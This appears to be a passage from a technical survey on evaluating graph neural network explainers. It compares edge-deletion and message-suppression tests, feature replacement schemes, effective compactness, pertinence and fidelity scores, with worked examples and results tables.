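The two GraphSAGE networks had the same weights, so the difference between them comes from the aggregator alone. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, an averaging layer that multiplies each message by the number of incoming arcs violates both, but the violations cancel and the layer behaves like a sum.

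The two operations can also produce different blank graphs. If the tester structurally deletes every edge of a molecule, the nitrogen in a GCN keeps only its connection to itself, with a coefficient of 1. Suppressing every message instead leaves that coefficient at 0.25. Insertion curves for the same ranking can therefore start from different outputs.

### Building a ranking one way and testing it another

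Many explainers remove or weaken edges to compute their scores, so they also have to use one of the two operations. Kasanishi and colleagues adapted LIME to graphs by scaling the messages along random sets of edges, but their test removed edges from the graph. On Cora, the adapted LIME had an area of 2.13, against 0.57 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for a random order. A simple baseline that removed each edge on its own and scored it by the fall in output, much as the test did, got 2.14. The mismatch seems to have made little difference to LIME's result, at least over the first five edges.

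The way arcs are removed can change how an explainer ranks them. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two nodes' averages. The first node receives the messages 6, 6 and 6, and the second receives 3 and 0, so the output is 7.5. An explainer scores each arc by how much the output falls when that arc alone is removed. Suppression sets a message to zero but still counts it in the average, so removing a 6 lowers the output by 2, removing the 3 lowers it by 1.5, and the 6s rank first. Structural deletion drops the message from the average entirely, so removing one 6 changes nothing, because the other two still average 6. Removing the 3 still lowers the output by 1.5, so it ranks first, followed by the 6s.

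Removing the top two arcs of each ranking by each method gives these deletion areas, with each step counted as one unit:

| Ranking built with | Tested by structural deletion | Tested by suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Structural deletion | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Suppression | 0 | 4.00 |

Each ranking has the larger area in the test that matches how it was built. A tester who used only structural deletion would conclude that the second ranking was worthless, although it outperforms the first under suppression.

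Di Mauro and colleagues ran this two-by-two comparison on trained networks. They used Integrated Gradients with an adjustable gate on each arc. To build the structural ranking, they placed the gates before the degree normalisation or attention. To build the suppression ranking, they placed them after it, directly on the messages. They then removed the top-ranked arcs in steps of 10 per cent, up to 50 per cent, and computed

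$$F_{OP} = \int_0^{0.5} \Big[\Phi(\text{original}) - \Phi(\text{top fraction } q \text{ of ranking } O \text{ removed by method } P)\Big]\,dq$$

where $\Phi$ is the output they read, and $O$ and $P$ are each either $S$ for structural or $M$ for message suppression. The class stays fixed throughout. Two contrasts compare the rankings within each test, and their sum is the interaction:

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

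In the example with two nodes, $C_S$ is 2.25, $C_M$ is 0.75 and $D$ is 3. A positive $D$ means that the structural ranking does relatively better in the structural test than in the suppression test. Both rankings win their own tests only when both contrasts are positive, but $D$ can be positive when only one of them is.

The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets. The five real ones were MUTAG, Mutagenicity, BACE, Tox21 (another set of molecules) and Reddit-Binary. The four synthetic ones were BA-2Motifs, two others with planted shapes, and a new task, Synth-Dist, where the network has to tell whether two "house" shapes are close together or far apart. Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, which they call a cell, using ten random seeds for each depth from two to five layers. They explained up to 50 test graphs per network.

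Of the 22 cells, the nine with GINs served as controls, since the theory predicts no gap between the two tests for GINs. The tests agreed in all nine, differing by less than 0.00001 in the logit, which is consistent with rounding error. The GCN and GATv2 cells for Tox21 were excluded because those networks gave nearly the same answer for every molecule, which left eight GCN cells and three GATv2 cells.

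The table gives the results for the logit of the predicted class. The last two columns come from a second experiment with GNNExplainer, using one mask that acts on messages and one that acts before normalisation.

| Dataset and network | Integrated Gradients, $C_S$ | Integrated Gradients, $C_M$ | Integrated Gradients, $D$ | GNNExplainer, $C_S$ | GNNExplainer, $C_M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 | 1.380 | −0.319 |
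| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 | −0.141 | −0.705 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.497 | 0.083 | −0.259 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 | 0.230 | −0.021 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 | 0.093 | −0.045 |
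| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 | 0.105 | 0.030 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 | 0.189 | 0.036 |

With Integrated Gradients, the interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 cells, and in each of those it was positive for all ten seeds. In nine cells, each ranking did better than the other on the test that matched its construction. The areas cover half of the removal range, so doubling a contrast gives the average difference in the logit. On the structural test for Mutagenicity with a GCN, the structural ranking lowered the logit by an average of about 1.8 more than the suppression ranking did.

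Both exceptions are synthetic datasets. On Synth-Dist, the suppression ranking did better on both tests, though its lead was much larger on its own test. On BA-2Motifs, the overall interaction was too uncertain to support a conclusion, and it varied with depth, from 0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

A ranking built with one operation unsurprisingly does well when tested with the same operation, and RISE may benefit in the same way on images. A comparison between two explainers may therefore partly measure which one removes edges in the same way as the test.

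The pattern was much weaker for GNNExplainer: each mask beat the other on its matching test in only four cells. In four others, including BA-2Motifs, the structural mask did better on both tests. On BA-MultiShapes, each mask did worse than the other on its matching test. These results are less reliable, because running GNNExplainer again on the same graph often gave a quite different ranking. In a pilot, the rankings had not clearly settled even after 1,600 rounds of optimisation, and the main experiment used only 100.

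Di Mauro and colleagues also used both tests to score each ranking from GNNExplainer's message mask, the kind of mask found in a widely used software library. The areas differed clearly in seven of the 11 cells. Suppression gave the larger area in five of these and structural deletion in two, so a tester can't correct for the choice of test by adding a constant.

### Which output to read

A tester also has to decide which number to plot. Di Mauro and colleagues compare three, all computed from the same runs of the network. The first is the logit $z_c$ of the fixed class $c$. The second is the margin, which compares that logit with those of all the other classes:

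$$\text{margin} = z_c - \log\sum_{k\neq c} e^{z_k}$$

The third is the probability of the class. The margin is the logarithm of the odds, so probability and margin always rise and fall together. The logit can change independently of both. If removing an edge changes the logits of two classes from 4 and 1 to 2 and −1, the logit of the first class falls by 2, but its margin stays at 3 and its probability at 0.95. A deletion curve for the logit would show a large effect from removing that edge, even though the prediction hasn't changed.

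Probabilities have a different drawback, which is that they barely change while the network is confident. When the margin falls from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982, so the network can lose half its margin while the curve stays almost flat. An equal fall in the margin changes the probability much more once it is near 0.5.

The choice of logit, margin or probability as the output changed some of the results for Integrated Gradients. The interaction was positive in 10, nine and 10 cells, respectively, and each ranking won its own test in nine, eight and nine. The counts are similar, but the cells aren't all the same. Compared with the logit results, SPMotif lost its interaction for the margin and the probability, while BA-2Motifs gained one for the probability. For GNNExplainer's message mask on BA-2Motifs, suppression gave the larger area for the logit and structural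 deletion gave the larger area for the probability, although the rankings and removals were the same.

### Arcs or whole edges

In their main experiment, Di Mauro and colleagues ranked the two arcs of each undirected edge separately, so a molecule with 20 bonds had 40 ranked units. Removing the arc from an oxygen to a nitrogen stops the nitrogen from receiving the oxygen's message, but the oxygen still receives the nitrogen's. This half-removed bond has no chemical meaning and never occurs in the training data of a network trained on undirected graphs.

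The alternative is to add the scores of the two arcs and remove both arcs together. For Integrated Gradients, the total still equals the change in output that the scores explain, but the order can change. If one bond's arcs score 5 and −4 and another's score 2 and 2, the first bond has the highest-ranked arc, but the second bond ranks higher when the scores are added, with 4 against 1.

When the two directions of each edge were treated as one unit, the interaction was positive in all 11 cells, and each ranking did best on its own test in all 11. On BA-2Motifs, $D$ rose from −0.263 to 0.332. This suggests that the one cell without a clear interaction in the main experiment lacked one partly because the two directions were treated as separate units. Ties mattered much less, since breaking them in 20 random ways didn't change any cell's result.

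### Choosing between the two operations

Di Mauro and colleagues don't regard either operation as the correct one. Structural deletion suits questions about the relation itself, such as whether the network would still classify a molecule as mutagenic if two of its atoms were not bonded. Suppression suits questions about the computation, such as whether the prediction depended on the message passed along that bond. But structural deletion can produce molecules that make no chemical sense, and suppression can put the network into internal states that never arose in training.

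They also warn against reading a larger deletion area as proof of a better explanation, since it shows only that the output is sensitive to that way of removing edges. Their evidence is limited because all three GATv2 cells involve molecules, so they can't separate the effect of attention from that of the data. They also chose the logit as the main output after an earlier, discarded run, though before seeing the results of the final comparison.

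They advise reporting the operation, the output, the target class and the unit of removal with any score, and running both operations when the question doesn't determine which one to use. One operation is enough for a GIN that adds its messages.

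## Removing and restoring node features

Removing every bond from a molecule leaves its atoms' features in place, so an edge curve can't show how much the network relied on those features. To draw a feature curve, the tester keeps the nodes and edges and replaces values in the feature matrix $X$. This is closer to RISE's test on images, because the network needs a number for every entry of $X$, just as an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. But the columns of $X$ have different meanings, and in many datasets most of the entries are already zero.

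### Entries, columns and rows

A graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ features has $n \times m$ entries. Cora has 2,708 papers and records which of 1,433 words each one contains, which makes almost 3.9 million entries. A tester can rank them in three ways:

- as single entries, such as one word in one paper
- as columns, with one score for a word across all the papers
- as rows, with one score for all the words in a paper

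PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for graph networks, supports all three. Its documentation describes the setting for single entries as masking "each feature across all nodes", which is easy to mistake for the column option.

The choice can change the curve. Suppose the word "neural" raises the output by 0.4 when it appears in the classified paper and lowers it by 0.4 when it appears in a cited one. Replacing the whole column leaves the output unchanged, although the network uses the word in both places. Some explainers don't allow a choice. For example, GNNExplainer, as Ying and colleagues describe it, learns one feature mask for all the nodes in an explanation, so its scores can rank only columns.

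Replacing a whole row is different from deleting the node. Suppose a paper $u$ connects the classified paper to a third paper, $w$, in a two-layer network. If the tester sets the features of $u$ to zero, $u$ still passes on what it receives from $w$, whereas deleting $u$ cuts $w$ off from the classified paper. PyTorch Geometric contains both operations. The function for masked predictions in *explainer.py* multiplies $X$ by the mask, so a removed entry becomes zero. The function in *explanation.py* that returns everything outside an explanation deletes whole nodes, even when the scores belong to single entries, so a tester who uses it with feature scores is testing nodes.

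### Zero, the mean and borrowed values

Zero often carries information. In Cora, a zero means that the paper doesn't contain a particular word, so changing a 1 to zero deletes the word and leaves features that an ordinary paper could have. But features that are already zero stay the same, so if the network classified a paper partly because the word "genetic" was missing, a deletion curve with zero as the replacement value can't show it.

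The absent words also distort the area. Suppose a paper contains 20 of the 1,433 words, each adds equally to the output, and removing all 20 lowers the output from 1 to 0. An explainer that lists the paper's own words in alphabetical order, followed by all the absent ones, gets a deletion AUC of 0.007, against 0.5 for a random order, even though its ranking uses no information about the network. If one word alone determined the output, ranking it first instead of twentieth would improve the AUC by only 0.013. It is therefore better to rank only the entries that the replacement would change.

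Datasets usually store atom types as one-hot features, groups of entries in which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. With entries for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, a nitrogen atom is $(0, 1, 0)$. Setting its 1 to zero gives $(0, 0, 0)$, which represents no element and does not occur in the training data. Copying only the carbon entry from a carbon atom gives $(1, 1, 0)$, which represents both elements at once. Copying all three entries gives $(1, 0, 0)$, a valid encoding of carbon, so a one-hot group works best when ranked as a single unit.

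A common alternative to zero is the feature's average value. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021), an explainer based on Shapley values, uses the dataset mean because graph networks can't handle missing values. Using the mean lets the tester remove a feature whose value is already zero, because the entry changes. But if a word appears in 1 per cent of papers, its entry changes only from 0 to 0.01, a value that no paper has.

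Ying and colleagues had noticed that masking with zeros can overlook important features whose values are close to zero. While GNNExplainer learns its mask, it therefore fills the gaps with values drawn from the data:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z)\odot F$$

Here $X_S$ holds the original features, $F$ is the mask, $Z$ is a random draw from the observed values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The formula keeps the original value where the mask is 1 and uses the drawn value where it is 0. *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) describes the same formula but draws $Z$ from a normal distribution with the feature's mean and standard deviation. For the word in 1 per cent of papers, a value of 1 would then lie ten standard deviations from the mean, so a draw would almost never come close to 1. Drawing from the observed values would give a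 1 about once in a hundred draws.

A tester can also borrow values from one particular example, such as a node that the network puts in another class. This changes the question from whether the network needs the feature to whether the feature separates this node from that one. Even in a linear model, the choice can reorder the features completely. Suppose the output is $a - 2b + 0.5c$:

| Feature | Value at this node | Mean | Borrowed value | Fall in output with zero | Fall with the mean | Fall with the borrowed value |
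|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| $c$ | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The best ranking is $c, a, b$ when the filling is zero, $c, b, a$ when it is the mean, and $b, a, c$ when it is the borrowed values. All three describe the same model correctly. The best ranking also depends on the filling for images, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the order of more than 15 explainers on a deletion test depended heavily on it. With node features, though, the tester often knows what a value means and can choose a filling accordingly.

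### Separate curves for edges and features

Edges and features are better ranked separately, because the features would far outnumber the edges in a single ranking. If a prediction in Cora depends on 30 papers with 50 links between them, that ranking would contain 42,990 feature entries and only 50 edges.

Removing edges and removing node features have overlapping effects, because a message needs both an edge to travel along and features to carry. If a neighbour's message adds 4 to the output, the output falls by 4 whether we remove the edge, set the neighbour's features to zero, or do both. An edge curve and a feature curve can therefore both measure the effect of the same message, so good scores on the two aren't independent evidence.

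Duval and Malliaros avoid some of this overlap by scoring individual features only for the classified node and scoring every other node as a whole. However, their explainer can't identify which features of a neighbour mattered.

Separate curves for node features and edges show which kind of input a network uses. In *GInX-Eval*, networks fine-tuned on graphs with most of their edges removed kept most of their predictive power on some real datasets, possibly because the features mattered more than the edges.

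*Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* also draws curves for features. Its feature-insertion curve starts with all the features empty and the edges in place. The table gives the median scores for GINs that predict links in Cora, in PubMed (another citation network) and in a network of interactions between drugs. A random order scores 0, and higher is better. Deconvolution is related to the gradient methods, but it suppresses negative signals as it works back through the neural network.

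| Explainer | Cora, insertion | Cora, deletion | PubMed, insertion | PubMed, deletion | Drugs, insertion | Drugs, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Deconvolution | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| LRP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | −0.36 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

The deletion scores may look poor because of their scale. These networks multiply the final states of the two nodes and convert the result to a probability, so states of zero give 0.5. If removing all the features lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and a random order gives a straight line between them, the area below that line is 0.75. Only 0.25 lies above the floor of 0.5, so no ranking could score more than 0.33. The 0.31 for Integrated Gradients on Cora would then be close to the maximum. Insertion scores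 don't have this limit, because the output can rise to 1.

The high insertion scores on Cora also need some caution, because the random order mixes the few words a paper contains with the many it lacks. An explainer can easily beat that order by putting the words that are present first.

Edges and features overlap in another way in the drug network. Its nodes had no features of their own, so the experiment used vectors computed from the network's connections. Deleting an edge leaves those vectors unchanged, so they may still contain information about the edge.

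Agarwal and colleagues also test nodes, edges and features with separate masks, but at only one cutoff. They keep the top quarter of the features, set the rest to zero and measure how much the predicted probabilities change. On their synthetic graphs, the best explainer for features, a plain gradient, was only 0.001 better than random scores. The cutoff may have contributed to this discouraging result. Their basic dataset has 11 features, four of them informative, so keeping a quarter leaves at most three and removes at least one informative feature even when the ranking is perfect.

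### Effective compactness

Nerini and colleagues count how many changes an explainer needs to overturn a prediction. They call this number effective compactness, and a lower one is better. For edges, it is the number of removals at which their deletion curve stops. For features, they borrow values from real examples, as follows:

1. For each class, choose a reference node, the medoid, which is the member of the class closest to the others overall. Use only the references whose predicted class differs from that of the node being explained.
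2. Make a list with one score for each feature of the explained node. Add one score for each feature of its neighbours, taking the highest score that any neighbour has for that feature.
3. Sort the list from highest score to lowest.
4. Replace the features in that order with values from the reference. A feature of the explained node gets the reference node's value. A neighbour feature changes in all the neighbours at once, with values from the reference's own neighbours, which the program pairs with them at random.
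5. Stop when the predicted class changes or after 100 replacements, and record the number.
6. Repeat with the other references and keep the lowest number.

"Neighbours" here means all the other nodes that can influence the prediction. The method also works for links, where the list contains the features of both end nodes. Regression has no classes, so the references come from examples whose predictions are one standard deviation above or below the original, and the tester stops when the output passes a threshold.

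Pooling the neighbours keeps the list short. A paper in Cora has 2,866 ranked units however many neighbours it has, whereas ranking each paper's features separately would give 42,990 units for a group of 30 papers. But taking the maximum can put the features in the wrong order. Suppose one feature has scores of 0.9, 0 and 0 in three neighbours, and another has 0.5 in each. The maximum ranks the first feature higher, although step 4 replaces a feature in all three neighbours, and the second feature's scores add up to 1.5, compared with 0.9 for the first. An explainer may therefore score worse because of the pooling, as GNN-LRP could because of the greedy rule for nodes.

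Nerini and colleagues justify the limit of 100 by arguing that nobody can meaningfully inspect an explanation that needs more changes than that. The limit makes the averages harder to interpret, since a prediction that would need 101 changes counts the same as one that never changes.

### Pertinence and ties

Pertinence works for these replacements as it does for edge removals. For one random order, it is

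$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[C_{\mathrm{del}}(k) < C_{\mathrm{rand}}(k)\big]$$

$C_{\mathrm{del}}(k)$ is the output after $k$ changes in the explainer's order, $C_{\mathrm{rand}}(k)$ is the same for the random order, and $K$ is the number of changes at which the explainer's curve stopped. The final score averages $p$ over 30 to 100 random orders and, for features, over all references.

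Nerini and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a random ranking. This would be right if the two curves never met, but ties count against the explainer, and their effect can be large. Suppose a node has three edges and only one matters. Removing it lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.6, which isn't enough to change the class, so the curve runs through all three removals. A perfect explainer removes that edge first, and its curve is 0.6, 0.6, 0.6. The random order does one of three things, each equally likely:

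| Position of the important edge in the random order | Random curve | Steps at which the explainer is strictly lower |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 of 3 |
| Second | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 1 of 3 |
| Third | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 2 of 3 |

The perfect explainer averages 0.33, and a random ranking averages 0.15. Counting each tie as half a success would raise these scores to 0.67 and 0.5.

Nerini and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that ties are frequent when there are few features or when many are relevant. Yet they advise practitioners to reject explanations that score below 0.5, which would rule out the perfect ranking in this example.

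Low scores can also come from the references. If a class consists of several distinct clusters, its medoid may not represent the nearest alternative well. The replacements then move the node in no consistent direction, and replacing features in random order can change the output almost as fast as following a good ranking.

### The benchmark

Nerini and colleagues tested eight explainers on ten tasks, generating about two million explanations. The tasks came from five datasets, each with one task on nodes and one on edges. These are the averages for node classification, over Cora, a network of GitHub developers and the synthetic graphs of BA-Shapes:

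| Explainer | Feature pertinence (high is good) | Edge pertinence (high is good) | Feature changes needed (low is good) | Edge removals needed (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 43.1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
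| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 67.9 | 39.6 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

GNNExplainer does nearly as well as the best methods on features but scores close to 0.5 on edges, while Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, which both suppress negative gradients, show the opposite pattern. A single combined score would have hidden this difference. GraphMask also needed the most changes on both measures of effective compactness. Ties don't affect these measures, so its low edge score is probably not due to ties alone.

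Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient also had the two highest feature pertinence scores in the other three groups of tasks. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default because it does about as well as Integrated Gradients in a small fraction of the time. However, *GInX-Eval* found gradient-based explainers no better than random on edges.

They suggest that gradient methods do well because they have direct access to the network's weights, whereas GNNExplainer and GraphMask rely on random perturbations. This doesn't fit the feature scores very well, since Saliency also uses gradients and scores 0.61 against GNNExplainer's 0.90. GNNExplainer also learns its mask by following the network's gradients.

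A simpler explanation may be that Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, so words absent from a paper score exactly zero. Integrated Gradients also gives them zero if its baseline is zero. Saliency doesn't multiply by the value, so it can rank an absent word first. Most words are absent from both the explained paper and the reference, so replacing them changes nothing, and an explainer that ranks them highly wastes steps. Some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.61 could come from separating present words from absent ones, which can be done without the network. The random orders in the benchmark can't rule this out, but a control that ranked features by their size alone would help test it.

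The benchmark covers only explainers that score both features and edges, handle all the tasks and have an open-source licence. These criteria excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP. Nerini and colleagues' code is proprietary, though they offer selected parts on request. Others must rebuild the tests from the published pseudocode, which doesn't specify some details, such as how to measure the distances that determine a medoid.

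### Deleting whole fields from a weather model

*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) does include a control for size. GNN-VIEW is an interactive tool for inspecting graph networks that forecast the weather or the ocean. The weather model in the paper's tests takes the state of the atmosphere at two times, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours later. Its input has 166 fields, each containing one variable at one time over the whole globe, with about 4.8 million entries in total. Each explanation covers one predicted number, such as the temperature at one place.

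The model predicts quantities instead of classes, so there is no class probability to follow. Lucatelli and colleagues plot how far the prediction moves in either direction,

$$\big|f(x) - f(x_{\mathrm{removed}})\big|$$

in standard deviations of the predicted variable. This gives a deletion area, for which high is good. They remove an input by setting it to zero, but here zero *is* the mean, because the model receives each variable with its training average subtracted.

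They delete the inputs at two levels. One test removes single entries, starting with those with the largest absolute Integrated Gradients scores. The other removes whole fields, since the tool shows its users a ranking of fields. A field is a column of the feature matrix, and its score is the sum of the absolute scores of its entries. This score can overrate a field whose effects cancel. If a field raises the prediction by 3 in one region and lowers it by 3 in another, its score is 6, but deleting the field may leave the prediction unchanged.

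With millions of entries, the tester can't run the model after each removal, so Lucatelli and colleagues space the steps logarithmically and average the curve over them. The first ten entries take up about 15 per cent of the axis, as much as entries 100,000 to a million. The score therefore depends far more on the top of the ranking than it would with evenly spaced steps.

They never remove the most recent value of the predicted variable at the target location. A skip-connection copies this value straight to the output, and the rest of the network only adds a correction. If the last temperature was two standard deviations above average and the correction is small, removing that value moves the prediction by about two standard deviations. Any ranking that put it first would have a large deletion area, even if the rest of its order was random. Always keeping this value makes the test more demanding,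 but the result then covers only the other inputs. For a slowly changing variable like temperature, the copied value may be the most important input.

The tests compare each ranking with random orders, and the single-entry test also includes an order based on the size of the inputs. This size control matters because removing an input resets it to its mean, which changes an unusually high or low value more than an ordinary one. A ranking could therefore do well just by listing the unusual values first, much as an explainer for Cora could do well by listing the words that are present.

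Lucatelli and colleagues also tested whole fields more directly. They removed each of the 166 fields on its own, recorded how much the prediction changed, and correlated these changes with the fields' scores and, separately, with the fields' sizes.

They ran the tests on two predictions made during Hurricane Laura in 2020, on 50 random targets, and on the 50 targets where the model had made its largest errors. They conclude that Integrated Gradients identifies the fields that drive the prediction rather than just the largest ones, and that Input×Gradient also does well. For Hurricane Laura, the largest fields and the highest-scoring ones overlapped somewhat, but the correlations separated the two explanations.

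Integrated Gradients has the advantage of using the same replacement values as the deletion test, in this case the average state of the atmosphere, and neither control removes this advantage. RISE has the same advantage on images.

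## Curves compared with single-cutoff fidelity scores

Most papers on graph explanations report fidelity scores at one explanation size, such as the top ten edges, instead of a full curve. Fidelity+ measures how much the network's output changes when those edges are removed, and fidelity− measures how much it changes when only those edges are kept. These scores are single points on the deletion and insertion curves, so choosing a different size can reverse a comparison between two explainers.

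### The two scores as points on curves

Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, a framework for comparing explainers on node classification, credit the two measures to a survey by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. Let $S_i$ be the explanation of example $i$, $G_i$ its complete graph, and $G_i \setminus S_i$ what remains without the explanation. With $f_c$ for the probability of class $c$, the probability forms over $M$ examples are

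$$\mathrm{fid}_+^{\mathrm{prob}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[f_c(G_i) - f_c(G_i\setminus S_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{fid}_-^{\mathrm{prob}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[f_c(G_i) - f_c(S_i)\big]$$

The accuracy forms count changes in the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$\mathrm{fid}_+^{\mathrm{acc}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(G_i\setminus S_i) = \hat y(G_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{fid}_-^{\mathrm{acc}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(S_i) = \hat y(G_i)\big]$$

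A high fidelity+ means that the prediction needs the explanation. A low fidelity− means that the explanation is enough to produce the prediction.

If the explanation consists of the $k$ highest-ranked units, fidelity+ is how far the deletion curve has fallen after $k$ steps, and fidelity− is how far the insertion curve is below the original output after $k$ steps. In the four-patch example, the correct ranking with a cutoff of two patches has a fidelity+ of 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 and a fidelity− of 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20. Averaging over every cutoff with the trapezoid rule gives 0.60 for fidelity+, which is the original output minus the deletion AUC, and 0.30 for fidelity−, which is the original output minus the insertion AUC. The accuracy forms also correspond to points on curves, since fidelity+ is one minus loyalty and fidelity− is one minus the accuracy that ACC-AUC averages.

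This only works if the tester either keeps or removes each unit completely. Amara and colleagues also test "soft" masks, which scale each edge by its score. Two explainers that rank the edges identically can then get different fidelities, because the scores themselves affect the output.

### Differences in sign, class and name

The class $c$ can be the true label or the network's prediction. Amara and colleagues support both, since some users want to understand the data and others the network. When the prediction is wrong, the choice can change the sign of the score. Suppose a network gives a mutagenic molecule a 0.8 probability of being harmless, and removing a good explanation of this mistake lowers that to 0.3. Fidelity+ is then 0.5 for the predicted class and −0.5 for the true one.

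This matters most when the model is inaccurate. On one of the datasets in GraphFramEx, a graph of film actors, the GCN classified only 29 per cent of the nodes correctly. For the other 71 per cent, the accuracy form of fidelity+ for the true label registers a change only if removing the explanation makes the GCN's prediction correct.

Papers also differ in whether they keep the sign of the change. In the appendix to GraphFramEx, the probability forms keep the sign for the true label but take the absolute value for the predicted class. If removing the explanation lowers one molecule's probability by 0.3 and raises another's by 0.3, the average fidelity+ is 0 with signs and 0.3 without them. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the sign and notes that fidelity can be negative. The link with the areas above holds only for the signed form, because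 an absolute value counts a rise in the output as a fall.

Even the names aren't reliable. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define fidelity+ by *keeping* the explanation and fidelity− by removing it, the reverse of GraphFramEx. Their own preceding sentence describes fidelity+ as the effect of removing important parts, so this may be a slip. But they then copy GraphFramEx's combined score, which rewards a high fidelity+ and a low fidelity−. Under the printed definitions, an explanation that preserves every prediction by itself and changes every prediction when removed would get the worst possible score. (The paper's main results use a different measure.)

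Other papers use different names for much the same quantities. *PROVEX* (2025), on explaining alerts about computer intrusions, reports a "comprehensiveness" of 0.82 and a "sufficiency" of 0.15. "Sufficiency" here is the probability lost when only the explanation remains, so a low score means the explanation is sufficient. Agarwal and colleagues call their measure "graph explanation faithfulness", but it rises as explanations become less faithful.

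### What one cutoff hides, and what an area hides

Suppose two explainers rank the ten bonds of a molecule, and a tester deletes the bonds two at a time:

| Explainer | No bonds deleted | 2 bonds | 4 bonds | 6 bonds | 8 bonds | 10 bonds | Deletion AUC (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.485 |
| Q | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.385 |

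With a cutoff of two bonds, P has a better fidelity+ than Q, 0.40 to 0.10. With a cutoff of four, Q is ahead, 0.65 to 0.45. A paper that reported only one of these cutoffs would not show that the curves cross.

Q also has the better AUC, but most of its advantage comes from deletions beyond the fourth bond. A chemist who only looks at the top two bonds should prefer P. The full AUC gives equal weight to every deletion size, including sizes that nobody would regard as an explanation.

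A partial area, which stops at a chosen size, is a compromise. Averaged over the first four deletions, the output is 0.64 for P and 0.74 for Q, so P is ahead. Over the first six, the averages are 0.58 and 0.57, so Q is just ahead. A partial area therefore still depends on where it stops, though less abruptly than a single cutoff does. Di Mauro and colleagues, Kasanishi and colleagues, and Samek and colleagues all use partial areas but stop at different points, so their areas aren't comparable.

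Some papers instead report fidelity at several sizes. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) averages these scores, which amounts to a coarse partial area under the curve. It also measures how far each score lies from the average, which would help reveal a curve like Q's that changes sharply between two and four bonds.

### Comparing explanations of the same size

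A larger explanation usually has an advantage on both scores. The complete graph has a fidelity− of zero, and removing it leaves nothing to support the prediction. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that fidelity can favour redundant explanations, and uses agreement with human annotations as its main measure instead. Agreement with annotations avoids this bias, but it measures how plausible an explanation is to people rather than how faithful it is to the model.

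The usual remedy is to compare explanations of equal size. Amara and colleagues describe three ways to choose the size:

- **Sparsity** is the share of the graph left out. A sparsity of 0.7 keeps 6 bonds of a 20-bond molecule and 15 bonds of a 50-bond one.
- **A threshold** keeps every edge that scores above some value. The size then depends on the explainer's scale, and an explainer whose scores are all below 0.5 has an empty explanation at a threshold of 0.5.
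- **Top-k** keeps a fixed number of edges. Amara and colleagues prefer this because people can take in only so many edges, whatever the size of the graph.

A top-k cutoff can't distinguish between rankings on a graph with k or fewer edges. Benzene, for example, has only six bonds if the hydrogens are left out, so every ranking gives the same "top ten" and the same fidelity. Thresholds are also a problem because papers often don't state them, as *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* notes.

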